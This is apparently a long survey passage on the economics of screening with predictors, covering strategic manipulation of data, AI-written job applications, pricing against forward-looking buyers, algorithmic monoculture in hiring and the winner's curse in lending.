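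In Si and Zhou's model, this reversal occurs whenever both groups' tests are already so precise that more precision would hurt the designer. An investigator would find a bias against the second group by looking only at approvals, but a bias in its favour by looking only at recruitment.

A group with a noisier test does not always fare worse at the approval or pay stage either. *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* (2025) shows that, under some conditions, a group earns more on average if its signals are more informative and employers think more highly of it. But if employers overestimate both groups, members of a group with a useless test are paid according to the overestimate, while those with a perfect test are paid what their skill is worth.

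Groups can also differ in how easily they can raise their scores, for example because some families can afford coaching. Braverman and Garg construct cases in which two equally qualified groups face a single cut-off, chosen to maximize overall accuracy. That cut-off suits the larger group, and the smaller group suffers more errors whether raising scores is easier or harder for its members. Adding the right amount of noise makes accuracy equal for both groups, and in some of these cases it also raises overall accuracy. The right amount depends on how easily each group can raise its scores, which a designer would first have to estimate.

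### Laboratory evidence

Laboratory subjects have not behaved quite as the theory of precise tests predicts. In *Noisy signaling*, de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) varied the noise in an experiment where senders of high or low type could pay for a better signal. In theory, no equilibrium separates the two types when low types are common enough and there is little noise, but the subjects' signals separated them anyway. A model in which people learn from experience and imitate others could reproduce this behaviour. When noise increased, high types who tried to stand out spent more, as predicted, but the two types tended to behave more alike.

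This suggests that a precise test may work better in practice than equilibrium theory implies, at least until low types learn how much they can gain by imitating high types. But Jeitschko and Normann (2011), in *Signaling in Deterministic and Stochastic Settings*, report that low types are much more prone to signalling than high types, and that this is common in such experiments. If bad applicants are especially eager to prepare, a test could become harmful at a lower level of precision.

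Jeitschko and Normann also found more signalling with noise than without it when high types were common, the opposite of what happens in the small example. In their game, a receiver who cannot tell the types apart accepts everyone if most senders are high types. Without noise, high types can therefore take their preferred action and still be accepted, and only low types have to give up theirs to copy the high types. Si and Zhou's designer starts out pessimistic enough to reject everyone if there were no test, so this experiment provides little evidence about their result.

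Carlin, Kidd and Pot tested real investment in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*. In theory, equal promotion rates could either remove the stereotype or lead employers to patronise the disadvantaged group. The experiments easily produced the first outcome. Subjects also invested more than the theory predicted, which Carlin and colleagues attribute to a certainty effect, the tendency to put extra value on a sure outcome. If a test guarantees promotion to anyone with the skill, applicants may therefore invest more than its accuracy alone would justify.

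## When agents shape the data the predictor reads

The people being screened often produce the data that the predictor uses, and they may change it once they know how the designer will use it. A job applicant can exaggerate in a cover letter so that the employer's software rates them too highly. A buyer can turn down a price they would otherwise accept because the seller's software would use the purchase to set a higher price next time.

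### When some people can inflate their data more cheaply

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) gave the first problem its name. A designer publishes a rule for accepting people, and each person then changes their data if acceptance is worth the effort. If everyone finds this equally easy, the designer can correct for it. Suppose an employer wants applicants with a true score of at least 50, and the job is worth the effort of adding up to 3 points but no more. A cut-off of 53 then admits exactly the right people. But if half of the applicants can add 3 points and the other half can add 13, no single cut-off does so. A cut-off of 53 admits people in the second half with true scores as low as 40, while a cut-off of 63 excludes people in the first half with true scores below 60.

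Some people respond to a rule by actually improving. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (Naggita, 2026) studies rules that encourage this and discourage gaming. The models below assume that inflating a report adds nothing to quality.

Frankel and Kartik (2022), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show that a designer who can commit to a rule should give manipulable data less weight than a statistician would. Suppose an employer sets pay at a constant plus a weight β times each worker's reported quality, and wants pay to match true quality. A higher weight makes inflation more rewarding, so each worker's report equals true quality plus β times their gaming ability. If true quality and gaming ability are unrelated and both have a variance of 1, the average squared error in pay is

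(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term arises because pay reflects only part of the real differences in quality. The second is the error from paying for gaming, which the weight both encourages and rewards.

If the employer puts full weight on the reports, the error is 1, the same as if the employer ignored them. An employer who keeps adjusting the weight to fit the latest reports ends up at 0.68, with an error of 0.32. The best weight to commit to is 0.59, which reduces gaming enough to lower the error to 0.29. But once workers respond to a weight of 0.59, the weight that best fits their reports is 0.74, so the employer will be tempted to give them more weight than promised. If the variance of gaming ability rises to 100, the best weight falls to 0.16 and the error rises to 0.77.

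In *Scoring Strategic Agents*, Ball (2025) studies an intermediary, such as a credit bureau, that combines several features into one score. The most accurate score underweights some features to discourage people from distorting them, and overweights others so that the score is still right on average. Lenders do better if they see only this score, because a lender who saw every feature would go back to the best-fitting weights, and borrowers would expect this and distort their data more.

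A test can also deter falsification by passing some unsuitable people, and *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) shows that the best test may do this. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants are suitable, and an unsuitable applicant can fake a suitable one's results at a cost of 0.7 times the value of approval. If the test passes only results that look suitable, all 40 unsuitable applicants fake them and pass. If it also passes 30% of poor results at random, faking raises their chance of passing by only 0.7, so they gain nothing by faking. Twelve unsuitable applicants then pass instead of 40. The approver sees only who passed, so it cannot identify those 12 and reject them.

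### Why reports lose their value

Frankel and Kartik's result and Ball's concern linear rules. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, ask what an employer could achieve with any rule, including one that offers applicants a choice of lotteries. The employer fills a fixed share of places and commits to the rule in advance. Applicants differ in observable quality, which summarises credentials and work history; in latent quality, which matters for the job but is known only to the applicant; and in manipulation ability, which makes it easier to exaggerate latent quality in a report. Qian and Yu assume that manipulation ability is unrelated to latent quality among applicants with the same observable quality.

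Suppose latent quality lies between 0 and 1, the job is worth 1 to every applicant, and the cost of exaggerating by e is (e/θ)², where θ is the applicant's manipulation ability. Exaggerating by more than θ then costs more than the job is worth, so an applicant with latent quality x can profitably send any report up to x + θ.

| Manipulation ability, equally likely anywhere in the range | Report required | Chance of meeting it with latent quality 0 | Chance with latent quality 1 |
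|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 10 to 11 | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 to 11 | 6 | 50% | 60% |

The employer can demand more when better software raises everyone's ability by the same amount. But if the software raises some people's ability much more than others', meeting the requirement depends mostly on ability and little on latent quality.

Qian and Yu prove that no rule can avoid this. Suppose two applicants have the same work record, but one is much better at manipulation. If the gap in manipulation ability is large enough compared with any gap in latent quality, the better manipulator can match the other's report with little more effort than the other puts in. Under any rule, the better manipulator's chance of a job therefore can't be much lower than the other's, even if the better manipulator has lower latent quality. As manipulation ability varies more widely across applicants,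 nearly every pair has such a gap. Since manipulation ability is unrelated to latent quality, applicants with high and low latent quality then have nearly the same chance of a job on average. The benefit of reports shrinks to zero, and the best rule hires almost the same people as a ranking by observable quality alone. Qian and Yu call this strategic feature collapse.

### An optional report

When the spread of abilities is finite, reports can still be somewhat useful, because even the best manipulator has limits. In the table's last case, an employer could require a report of 11.75. No one's ability exceeds 11, so nobody with latent quality below 0.75 would find this worthwhile. An applicant with latent quality 1 would meet the requirement 2.5% of the time. Few people qualify, but those who do have an average latent quality of about 0.92.

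Qian and Yu's dual-track rule uses this limit:

1. The employer admits applicants with strong records directly and asks them for no report.
2. Some applicants whose records would otherwise be too weak may send a report, and get in if it meets a very high requirement that depends on their record.
3. The employer raises the cut-off for direct admission slightly, to make room for those who qualify by report.

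For some cost functions, the employer does better by also offering a small chance of admission for a less demanding report. Qian and Yu prove that when abilities are widely spread, such rules capture nearly all the welfare that reports can still add. Welfare here is the value of the hires to the employer minus applicants' manipulation costs.

That remaining gain can be tiny. In one of Qian and Yu's examples, the employer hires half of the applicants, and an applicant's value is their percentile by work record plus four times their latent quality. Hiring on records alone yields 1.375 per applicant. If abilities in the groups eligible to report are spread over a range of 10, their formula implies that the optional report adds about 0.001 and fills less than 1% of the places. Seeing latent quality directly would add 0.385. Applicants hired through the report also gain little, because the burden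 of exaggerating enough to be hired nearly offsets the value of the job.

The employer also has to know the upper limit of manipulation ability. Suppose new software raises that limit from 11 to 12 and the employer keeps the requirement at 11.75. People with a latent quality of zero can now qualify, and the average quality of everyone who qualifies falls from 0.92 to 0.61. If ability has no upper limit, the optional report's benefit becomes negligible even compared with these small gains. An employer whose applicants get new tools every few months may therefore do better to rank records and ask for nothing else.

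### Requirements that cost applicants nearly everything

An employer that considers only the value of its hires has no reason to drop a useless requirement. Suppose manipulation abilities lie between 1,000 and 1,010, and the employer demands a report of 1,000 from everyone whose record is good enough. All of them can meet this demand, so the employer hires the same people it would have hired without the requirement. But a typical successful applicant spends about 99% of the job's value on exaggeration. Qian and Yu prove that this waste can approach the entire benefit applicants get from being hired when everyone's manipulation ability has grown much faster than the differences between people.

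In their example, the employer would do equally well without the report, so the result shows what an employer might do without harming itself, but not that employers are likely to do it. The result also suggests that an employer can easily test whether the report helps by waiving it for a random sample of applicants and checking whether its choices get worse. If they do not, dropping the requirement saves applicants effort without hurting the employer.

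### Evidence from AI-written applications

The most detailed evidence comes from Freelancer, a marketplace for commissioned work where applicants send a price and a short written proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to score each proposal from 0 to 18 on how well it was tailored to the job. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, raising this score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting their bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailored proposals took more time, and workers who spent more time applying were more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating.

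After March 2024, a one-standard-deviation increase in the score was worth only $15, and the score no longer predicted ratings. Proposals written with the platform's own AI tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among the AI-written proposals, those that took longer tended to score lower. The average time per application fell from about 1.5 minutes to 1.1, but applications per job rose from 29 to 63, so applicants together probably spent more time on each job.

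This comparison of two periods cannot separate the loss of the signal from everything else that AI changed in the market for coding. Galdin and Silbert used the earlier data to estimate a model of the market and simulated what would happen if proposals revealed nothing and took no time to write. Employers would hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Total surplus would fall by only 1%, because weaker workers tend to have lower costs and nobody would spend time on proposals. Workers would lose 4% of their surplus, while employers would gain slightly from lower wages.

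Employers who fall back on records may also learn little about workers' ability. In the same estimates, workers' observable characteristics, including their reputation on the platform, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Ranking workers by their records may therefore work poorly even if it is the best rule available in such a market.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of the same platform's AI tool in April 2023, using 5.8 million applications for two kinds of work. Only some membership plans included the tool, so they could compare workers with and without access before and after the launch. Access made cover letters more tailored by 0.16 standard deviations, and using the tool made them more tailored by 1.3. It also seemed to raise the chance that an employer would get in touch by about 5%, but that estimate did not hold up in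 robustness checks.

The effect on the market was clearer. The link between tailoring and being contacted weakened by 52%, and its link with job offers disappeared. Employers could not see who had used the tool, and they gave less weight to tailoring even in letters written without it. Workers who still wrote their own letters therefore benefited less from tailoring them. The link between a worker's reputation score and being contacted grew 22% stronger. Qian and Yu's theory predicts this shift towards observable quality, which could make it harder for newcomers to get started. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall rates of hiring or job completion, or in wages, over the five months after the launch.

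Writing assistance does not always lead employers to choose worse workers. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports an experiment with 480,948 people joining an online labour market in 2021. The researchers offered a randomly chosen half of them a tool that corrected spelling, grammar and style in their profiles but could not write text for them. Jobseekers in this half were 8% more likely to be hired in their first month, and those hired earned 10% more per hour. If good writing had mainly been a sign of ability, employers should have been disappointed with the workers they hired. But employers' private ratings showed no evidence of disappointment, and employers were just as likely to rehire these workers. Wiles and colleagues conclude that clearer writing helped employers recognise ability that was already there.

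These findings are compatible because the tools changed different things. In Galdin and Silbert's data from before ChatGPT, employers paid for signs that a worker had read and understood the job, but paid no measurable amount for general qualities such as correct English and a professional tone. A tool that corrects grammar leaves those signs intact, while one that writes a tailored proposal in seconds destroys their value as evidence. The experiment also covered only new members, so it does not show what would happen if every competitor had the same help.

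### Is manipulation ability unrelated to quality?

Qian and Yu's theorem depends on the assumption that manipulation ability reveals nothing about latent quality once the employer has seen an applicant's record. Their example is surgeons, whose skill at polishing a résumé with AI has little to do with their skill at surgery. In other jobs the two skills could be related, and it would then matter a great deal whether the relationship was positive or negative.

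Suppose ability rises with latent quality x, from 1 for the weakest applicants to 11 for the strongest. Abilities are as spread out as in the last row of the table, but the highest report worth sending is now 1 + 11x, and a requirement of 6.5 admits exactly the better half of applicants. If ability instead falls from 11 to 9 as latent quality rises, the highest report worth sending is 11 − x, so the weakest applicants can send higher reports than the strongest. The employer cannot fix this by preferring low reports, because anyone can send a low report without effort.

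Field evidence mostly shows weaker applicants gaining more from AI tools. On Freelancer, workers whose earlier letters were one standard deviation more tailored than average gained about half as much tailoring from access to the AI tool as the average worker did. For *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues asked 137 Dutch university students to write cover letters for real entry-level jobs at four large companies, and gave a random group access to ChatGPT. Recruiters who did not know who had used it rated that group's letters about 0.2 standard deviations higher, and the weaker applicants improved most.

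However, the students with ChatGPT were no more likely to be offered an interview. Their gains came in standard passages such as introductions, while recruiters cared more about motivation and clarity, which did not improve. In a second experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues found that 401 recruiters could not tell AI-assisted letters from others better than chance. When told which were which, recruiters gave higher ratings to good letters written without AI.

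These studies don't test the assumption directly, because they measure the quality of applications or writing, and a weak writer may be an excellent programmer. One finding also points the other way. On Freelancer, better writers spent more time editing the AI tool's drafts, and workers were more likely to receive an offer when they edited more. Skill in using AI may therefore go with other skills when applicants revise what the AI writes.

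An employer can try to choose tasks in which AI helps skilled people more. Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, distinguish routine effort, which AI makes more productive for everyone, from creative effort, which is more productive for people with greater expertise. In their model, a test separates candidates as long as creative effort contributes enough to the result. Once AI is so good at the routine part that nobody puts in creative effort, all candidates perform alike.

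Qiu and colleagues checked the distinction on nearly 1,500 scripts from Kaggle contests. Stronger contestants used about 50% more creative techniques than weaker ones, but the number of routine techniques was no higher. The contests took place before ChatGPT, so the data support the model's account of a world with weak AI but cannot show when tests stop working. As AI takes over more creative work, an employer would also have to keep changing the task.

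### When a purchase raises the next price

Unlike job applicants, buyers want the seller's predictor to underestimate them. Suppose a buyer wants an item in each of two periods and values it at the same amount both times, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The seller charges 0.5 in the first period, records whether the buyer accepts, and uses this to set the second price. The buyer discounts second-period gains to 80% of their value.

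A buyer who ignored the future would accept if their value were above 0.5. The seller would then charge 0.5 again after an acceptance and 0.25 after a refusal. But a buyer with a value of 0.6 who anticipates these prices will refuse. Accepting yields 0.1 now and 0.8 × 0.1 later, for a total of 0.18, while refusing yields 0.8 × 0.35, or 0.28.

The seller should expect such refusals and revise the second price. In equilibrium, buyers accept only if their value exceeds some threshold t. The seller then charges t after an acceptance and t/2 after a refusal, which is the best price for values between 0 and t. A buyer whose value is t gains t − 0.5 by accepting, with no later gain, and 0.8 × t/2 by refusing. These are equal when t = 5/6, so accepting raises the next price from 0.42 to 0.83. Only a sixth of buyers accept, although half value the item at more than 0.5.

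| Pricing | First-period revenue | Second-period revenue | Total revenue | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in both periods, whatever the buyer does | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 0.5, then a learned price; buyer ignores the future | 0.250 | 0.313 | 0.563 | 0.281 |
| 0.5, then a learned price; buyer looks ahead | 0.083 | 0.313 | 0.396 | 0.170 |
| 0.36, then a learned price; buyer looks ahead | 0.145 | 0.329 | 0.474 | 0.306 |

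(The last column counts both periods in full.)

If a seller tested the system on buyers who didn't yet know about it, revenue would rise by an eighth. Once buyers understood the system, revenue would be a fifth lower than with a fixed price. The seller can recover some of that loss by starting at 0.36, the best first price when buyers look ahead, but would still earn more by ignoring the record.

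The first remedy is therefore for the seller to commit to charging 0.5 both times. If buyers believe the promise, revenue returns to 0.5. As in a single sale, the promise is hard to keep, because the seller would rather charge less after a refusal. Deleting purchase records, or never linking them to a customer, makes the promise more credible.

### Learning from buyers who look ahead

A fixed price works well in this example because the seller already knows how values are distributed. A seller who does not know this needs to learn from buyers' behaviour. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies a seller who makes offers to the same buyer over many rounds, as an advertising exchange does. It measures how much revenue the seller loses compared with selling to a buyer who always answers honestly.

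When the buyer's value is fixed, one method starts with a high price and lowers it a little after each refusal. The price stays fixed once the buyer accepts, so accepting cannot raise it, but the buyer may still refuse in order to get a lower one. Suppose the price falls by 1% after each refusal, and the buyer values a gain at 90% of the same gain one round earlier. If sales continue indefinitely, the buyer accepts once the price is about 92% of their value. A more patient buyer, with a rate of 99% instead of 90%, waits until the price is about 50% of their value.

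Smaller price cuts make waiting less attractive but delay the first sale. If the price starts at 1, a buyer with a value of 0.5 and the lower level of patience refuses 78 times when the cuts are 1%. With cuts of 0.1%, the same buyer refuses about 700 times but then pays 99% of their value. Over a million rounds, 700 lost sales have little effect on revenue. Amin and colleagues prove that the average loss per round can shrink to zero as long as the buyer discounts the future. If the buyer is perfectly patient, every method loses a constant share of revenue, however long the seller has to learn.

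Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Learning of Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*, study repeated second-price auctions in which the seller does not know the distribution of values. If the seller keeps updating a common reserve price from everyone's bids, bidders have a reason to bid less than their value, which can reduce revenue. With several bidders, the seller can instead base each bidder's reserve only on the other bidders' past bids, so that bidders cannot raise their own reserves by bidding more.

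Ann might still gain by bidding high today to raise Ben's reserve. In an auction that first removes everyone below their reserve, this could remove Ben tomorrow and leave her with less competition. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh prevent this by letting only the highest bidder win. If Ben bids highest but below his reserve, the item goes unsold. If Ann bids highest and meets her reserve, she pays the higher of her reserve and the second-highest bid, whether or not Ben met his reserve. Honest bidding is then best for every bidder, and over time revenue approaches that of Myerson's optimal auction for the true distribution.

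This method assumes that bidders resemble one another. If they do not, Kanoria and Nazerzadeh find that the loss grows with the square of the differences between their distributions, so small differences cause little loss. A bidder who controls several accounts could still influence their own price, and a seller with only one buyer has no other data to use.

The remaining remedy is to use everyone's data but limit the influence of each bid. Huang, Liu and Wang (2018), in *Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders*, use methods from differential privacy, which adds randomness to a calculation so that no one person's data can change the probability of any result by more than a small factor. Suppose a buyer's response to one offer can change the probability of any future prices by at most 0.1%, and the buyer's future purchases are worth at most 20 to them in total. Refusing an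 offer then raises the buyer's later gains by at most about 0.02, so they will accept any price at least that far below their value. The randomness costs the seller some revenue, but Huang and colleagues show that the loss is small if each bidder takes part in only a small share of the auctions, or if bidders are impatient enough.

A seller that sets a customer's price using only other people's data ignores the customer's own history, which is often the best evidence of what that customer would pay. In its pricing experiment, ZipRecruiter tested its model on new customers, who could not lower the quoted price by refusing earlier offers. But a company that knew which of its characteristics the model used could have described itself differently to get a lower price.

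## Screening alongside others who use the same or a rival predictor

Employers and lenders rarely screen alone. An applicant rejected by one employer applies to the next, and a lender's pool of applicants depends on whom its rivals have refused. A predictor can therefore be worth buying for each employer or lender and still leave the market worse off.

### When every employer buys the better ranking

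Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that it can lower the total quality of the people hired, even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one candidate from the same pool. Each firm can buy a ranking from a common vendor or make its own, which is less accurate but independent of its rival's. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the remaining candidate it ranks highest.

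Suppose there are three candidates, one star and two others who are worth almost nothing to either firm. In one of the error models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. If the factor is 2 for private rankings and 2.15 for the shared one, a private ranking puts the star first 57.1% of the time and the shared ranking does so 59.5% of the time. Their formula then gives these chances of hiring the star:

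| Rankings used | First firm | Second firm | Either firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both private | 44.2% | 44.2% | 88.4% |
| First firm buys the shared ranking | 45.8% | 43.4% | 89.2% |
| Both buy the shared ranking | 43.6% | 43.6% | 87.1% |

Each firm does better by buying the shared ranking, whatever its rival does, but both do worse when both buy it than when neither does. When they share a ranking, the firms hire its top two candidates, so they miss the star whenever the star is ranked last. With private rankings, the second firm independently assesses a star whom the first firm overlooked.

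The loss arises only when the shared ranking is slightly better than the private ones. In this example, both firms buy it and end up worse off if it puts the star first between about 59.2% and 61.7% of the time. Above that range, the extra accuracy outweighs the loss of a second opinion. However, Kleinberg and Raghavan find a case with 15 candidates in which a firm would rather share its rival's ranking than use an independent one of equal accuracy.

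The losses in their examples are small. In one case with normally distributed errors, total quality is about 4% lower than with private rankings. Robert Kleinberg (not the Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 paper), Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that the best possible choice of tools yields at most twice the welfare of any equilibrium, however many firms and ranking tools there are. The bound requires that no hire have negative value, and that every tool be at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one.

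Losses can come close to that ceiling. Suppose a very large pool contains one star, one candidate who is nearly as good, and many who are worthless. One shared tool always ranks the star first but ranks everyone else at random. Another always puts both good candidates somewhere near the top, high enough that the firms would hire both if they all used it. Each firm prefers the first tool because it guarantees them the star if they happen to choose first. The firms then hire the star but almost certainly miss the other good candidate, so they lose nearly half the available value.

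### Chasing the same applicants

In these models the second firm knows whom the first has hired, so both fill their posts. If firms choose whom to interview at the same time, shared scores can also leave posts empty. In *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, Baek, Bastani and Chen (2026) study firms that all see the same score for a given applicant, which is the probability that the applicant will pass an interview. Each firm can interview only a limited share of the pool, and an applicant with several offers accepts one at random.

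Suppose two firms can each interview 20% of applicants, and an applicant who passes one firm's interview would pass the other's too. Each applicant's score is the probability of passing, and scores are uniform between 0 and 1. If both firms interview the top 20%, together they hire 18% of the pool. In equilibrium they divide the top 40% and hire 32% of the pool. Neither firm wants to interview someone the other is already interviewing, because even an applicant who is certain to pass would join it only half the time, while an applicant with a score of 0.6 whom nobody else interviews would join it 60% of the time.

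With more interviews to give, the firms overlap a little. The table shows the share of the pool they hire.

| Interviews per firm | Both interview the top scorers | An equilibrium | Best coordinated plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of applicants | 18.0% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| 35% of applicants | 28.9% | 40.6% | 45.5% |

In the second row, both firms interview applicants with scores above about 0.87, and only one interviews each applicant scoring between 0.43 and 0.87. Baek and colleagues find that the gain from avoiding rivals grows with the number of firms. When each firm can interview only a tiny share of the pool, N firms hire almost N times as many people in equilibrium as they would if they all interviewed the top scorers.

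To reach this equilibrium, a firm has to know how many rivals are interviewing each kind of applicant, which is hard to learn from its own records. Suppose a firm succeeds in hiring 10% of the people it interviews from one group and 15% from another. It would need to interview 162 people from each group to have a 90% chance of identifying the better one. Baek and colleagues conclude that the platform supplying the scores should also tell firms how much competition there is for each applicant. The problem is less serious when firms can go back to the pool after a failed search, which their model does not allow.

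### Rejection by everyone

Critics of monoculture worry most about applicants whom every employer rejects. This can happen because employers reject the same people or because they reject a lot of people. Suppose two employers each reject 40 of 100 applicants. They would both reject about 16 of the applicants if their decisions were independent, but all 40 if they used the same algorithm. Two independent employers who each rejected 63 applicants would also leave about 40 rejected by both. A second, different screener would help many of the people rejected by the shared algorithm, whereas the applicants facing two highly selective employers need more places.

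*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) measured this with records from pymetrics, a vendor that scores job applicants on how they play online games. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. On average, the vendor's models recommended against 41.8% of applications. The study counts these as rejections because employers rarely look further at those applicants.

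Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position had rejected 41.8% of its applicants independently, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues' own baseline uses each position's actual rejection rate, and the observed rate of complete rejection exceeded it for every number of applications. They also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. But applicants who applied at random to positions related to their earlier choices would need 25 applications to bring the risk of complete rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

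Some of this correlation has causes other than shared algorithms. Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so even different models used the same data. Good screeners should also agree to some extent, because they should reject the same unsuitable people. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the games predict job performance, so they cannot say how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes. They also analysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, and found that rejections were close to independent. But the experiment's designers had made those applications equally appealing, so the companies had few real differences in quality to agree on.

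Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that monoculture does not reduce the number of jobs. If employers fill a fixed number of posts, sharing an algorithm changes who ends up without a job but not how many people do. Separate algorithms can also leave out a strong candidate. If two firms each hire a different favourite, a candidate they both rank second gets no job.

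This is a good answer to the claim that a shared algorithm must raise unemployment, provided that firms keep searching until they fill their posts. In Baek and colleagues' model, firms do not keep searching, and a shared score reduces hiring. Hedden and Raghavan also consider whether the same people would be out of work year after year, and reply that any decent algorithm would update its rankings as people gain experience. Such updates protect applicants only if the vendor collects new data often enough.

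### Applicants whom other lenders have refused

A lender gains only the interest on a good loan but can lose the whole sum on a bad one, so it needs to consider why an applicant has come to it. Some applicants accept its offer because other lenders saw a problem and refused them, which is the lenders' version of the winner's curse.

Suppose 200 people want loans of the same size, of whom 160 will repay in full and 40 will repay nothing. Half apply first to lender A and half to lender B, and anyone refused tries the other. Each lender's test approves 90% of the people who will repay and 30% of those who won't, and the two tests err independently. Neither lender can tell who has already been refused.

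If B saw only its first-time applicants, it would approve 72 good borrowers and 6 bad ones. It would break even, before other costs, at an interest rate of 6/72, or 8.3%. But its pool also includes 8 good and 14 bad borrowers whom A has refused. B approves some of these too, which brings its average totals to 79.2 good loans and 10.2 bad ones and raises its break-even rate to 12.9%.

Now suppose A buys a better predictor that approves 95% of good borrowers and only 10% of bad ones. A then refuses more bad borrowers, who apply to B.

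| Tests | Break-even rate, A | Break-even rate, B | Good borrowers refused by both (of 160) | Bad borrowers who get a loan (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate and equally accurate | 12.9% | 12.9% | 1.6 | 20.4 |
| A's test improves | 4.1% | 15.1% | 0.8 | 14.8 |
| Both lenders use the original test and get the same results | 8.3% | 8.3% | 16 | 12 |

A's improvement raises B's costs even though B's test is as good as before. If the law capped interest at 14%, B could not cover its losses and would have to close. All 200 people would then apply to A, which would refuse 8 good borrowers, five times as many as the two lenders originally refused together. A would also make only 4 bad loans, so lending could still be more efficient overall, but A would have no competitor to keep its rates down.

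In the last row, a shared predictor removes the winner's curse because anyone A refuses would also fail B's test. Rates fall, but ten times as many good borrowers are shut out as with separate tests. *The Winner's Curse in Banking* (1997) presented the first empirical evidence that applicants refused by one bank worsen the pool for others, and also considered whether common credit scores reduce the problem.

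### Interest rates and access to credit

Whether better data helps a weaker lender compete depends on the kind of data. In *Information Span in Credit Market Competition*, He, Huang and Parlatore (2024) compare two banks with equally good data systems, one of which is a specialist that also knows borrowers through personal contact. If the data starts to cover things that only the specialist used to know, as when satellite images reveal how well a farmer manages crops, the other bank faces less of a winner's curse and competes harder.

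Measuring more precisely what both banks already see often has the opposite effect. Their data then agree more often, so the bank without personal contact is less likely to find a good borrower whom its rival has refused by mistake. Both banks more often want the same borrower, and the specialist can use its extra knowledge to decide how low a rate to offer.

In *Equilibrium Spillover of Big Data*, Farboodi, Kondor and Kurlat (2025) study how a new lender affects borrowers it does not serve. In their model, borrowers apply to the cheapest lenders first. Lenders with basic screening charge a low rate to borrowers who are easy to assess, lenders with advanced screening charge more to those who are harder to assess, and a third group lends to anyone at the highest rate. The basic lenders mistakenly approve some bad borrowers, which improves the pool for the other lenders.

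If new lenders use AI to assess the borrowers who are hardest to assess, they take customers from the lenders that accept anyone. Those lenders still have capital to lend, so they cut their rates, which benefits the borrowers who stay with them. Data-sharing rules that give new lenders data only on the easiest-to-assess borrowers can help the hardest-to-assess ones, but rules that cover a wider range of borrowers can hurt them. These are short-run results, since existing lenders in the model can change their rates but not their screening technology.

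Banks may also compete through collateral requirements, not only the interest rate. Dosis and Lashkarbolookie (2025), in *Collateral, Information and Welfare*, find that when financial technology companies get better information, banks can respond with loans that require collateral. The cost of that collateral offsets some of the benefit of better information.

Borrowers also adapt. *Searching for Approval* (Agarwal, Grigsby and colleagues, 2020) models borrowers who search for a loan knowing that lenders may refuse them. Risky borrowers expect refusals, so they accept expensive offers that a safer borrower would pass up. A high rate may reflect a sensible decision to stop searching rather than a lack of financial knowledge. Judging by their model, better AI screening could make the pool of people still looking for a loan riskier.

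*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) notes that lenders already use machine learning widely to decide on loans, but its effects on the market are unsettled. *FinTech Competition in Lending* (2025) describes the evidence on how information technology affects loan prices, defaults and data sharing as mixed. Most tests of underwriting models address the narrower question of whether a model predicts repayment. For SME Finance Forum's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2026), researchers combined credit-bureau records with bank-account data and compared the models' predictions with how borrowers repaid accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. Such a comparison cannot show how one lender's adoption of a model affects rates at other lenders.

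### Several AI screeners in one organisation

A designer can also get predictions about each applicant from several algorithms. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a single shared algorithm can do at least as well as many separate ones if it combines them all, though they are unsure how practical this is. The benefit of combining them depends on how often the algorithms make the same mistakes and how the designer combines their predictions.

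Sah and Stiglitz analysed the second choice. An organisation that accepts a proposal when any one reviewer approves it makes few exclusion errors but many inclusion errors. One that requires every reviewer's approval makes few inclusion errors but many exclusion errors. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) adds correlated errors to this analysis. In its model, each vote depends on a hidden score that is partly common to all the reviewers and partly specific to each one.

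The table shows the model's results for three AI reviewers, each of which correctly classifies 80% of good applicants and 80% of bad ones. It compares the case where their errors are independent with the case where their hidden scores have a correlation of 0.6.

| Approvals required | Good applicants rejected, independent | Bad applicants accepted, independent | Good applicants rejected, correlated | Bad applicants accepted, correlated |
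|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.8% | 48.8% | 6.4% | 36.6% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 10.4% | 17.0% | 17.0% |
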